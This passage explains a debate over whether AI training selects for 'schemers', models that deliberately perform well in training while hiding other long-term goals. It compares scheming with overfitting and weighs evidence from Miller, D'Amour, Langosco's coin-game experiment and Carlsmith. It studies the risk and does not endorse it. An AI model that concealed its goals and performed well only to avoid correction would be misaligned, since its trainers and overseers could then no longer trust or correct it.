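The comparison between overfitting and scheming is weakest when it comes to detection. An overfitted network fails on held-out data from the same source, but a schemer, which does well in training on purpose, would presumably also do well on similar held-out tasks. The success of ordinary networks on test data is therefore good evidence that counting the networks that fit the training data does not reliably predict which kind training will produce, but much weaker evidence that schemers are rare.

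Belrose and Pope also cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance in training predicts performance well even on test sets that look rather different. D'Amour and colleagues found almost no such relationship among their 50 copies of ResNet-50. Both results can be right, because a strong trend across models of very different quality may disappear among models with nearly the same accuracy. A schemer and an honest model that perform equally well in training are more like the models in the second group. But the 50 networks differed in how well they recognized altered images, which is not much like having different goals.

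In the discussion of the essay, a commenter raised an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that bears more directly on goals. They trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin to random places in about 2% of the training episodes was enough to correct this, even though many strange strategies would also have fitted those episodes. Another commenter replied that the result is little evidence about more capable systems, because scheming was far beyond this AI's abilities.

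A schemer also might not fit the training signal as well as an honest model. The two SVHN networks had equal training accuracy, whereas Carlsmith expects a schemer's extra reasoning to reduce its performance somewhat. Early in training, before a model understands its situation, training would also penalize a long-term goal whenever pursuing it reduced the reward. If these effects are large enough, training could select against schemers, and the underdetermination argument would not apply to the two kinds of model.
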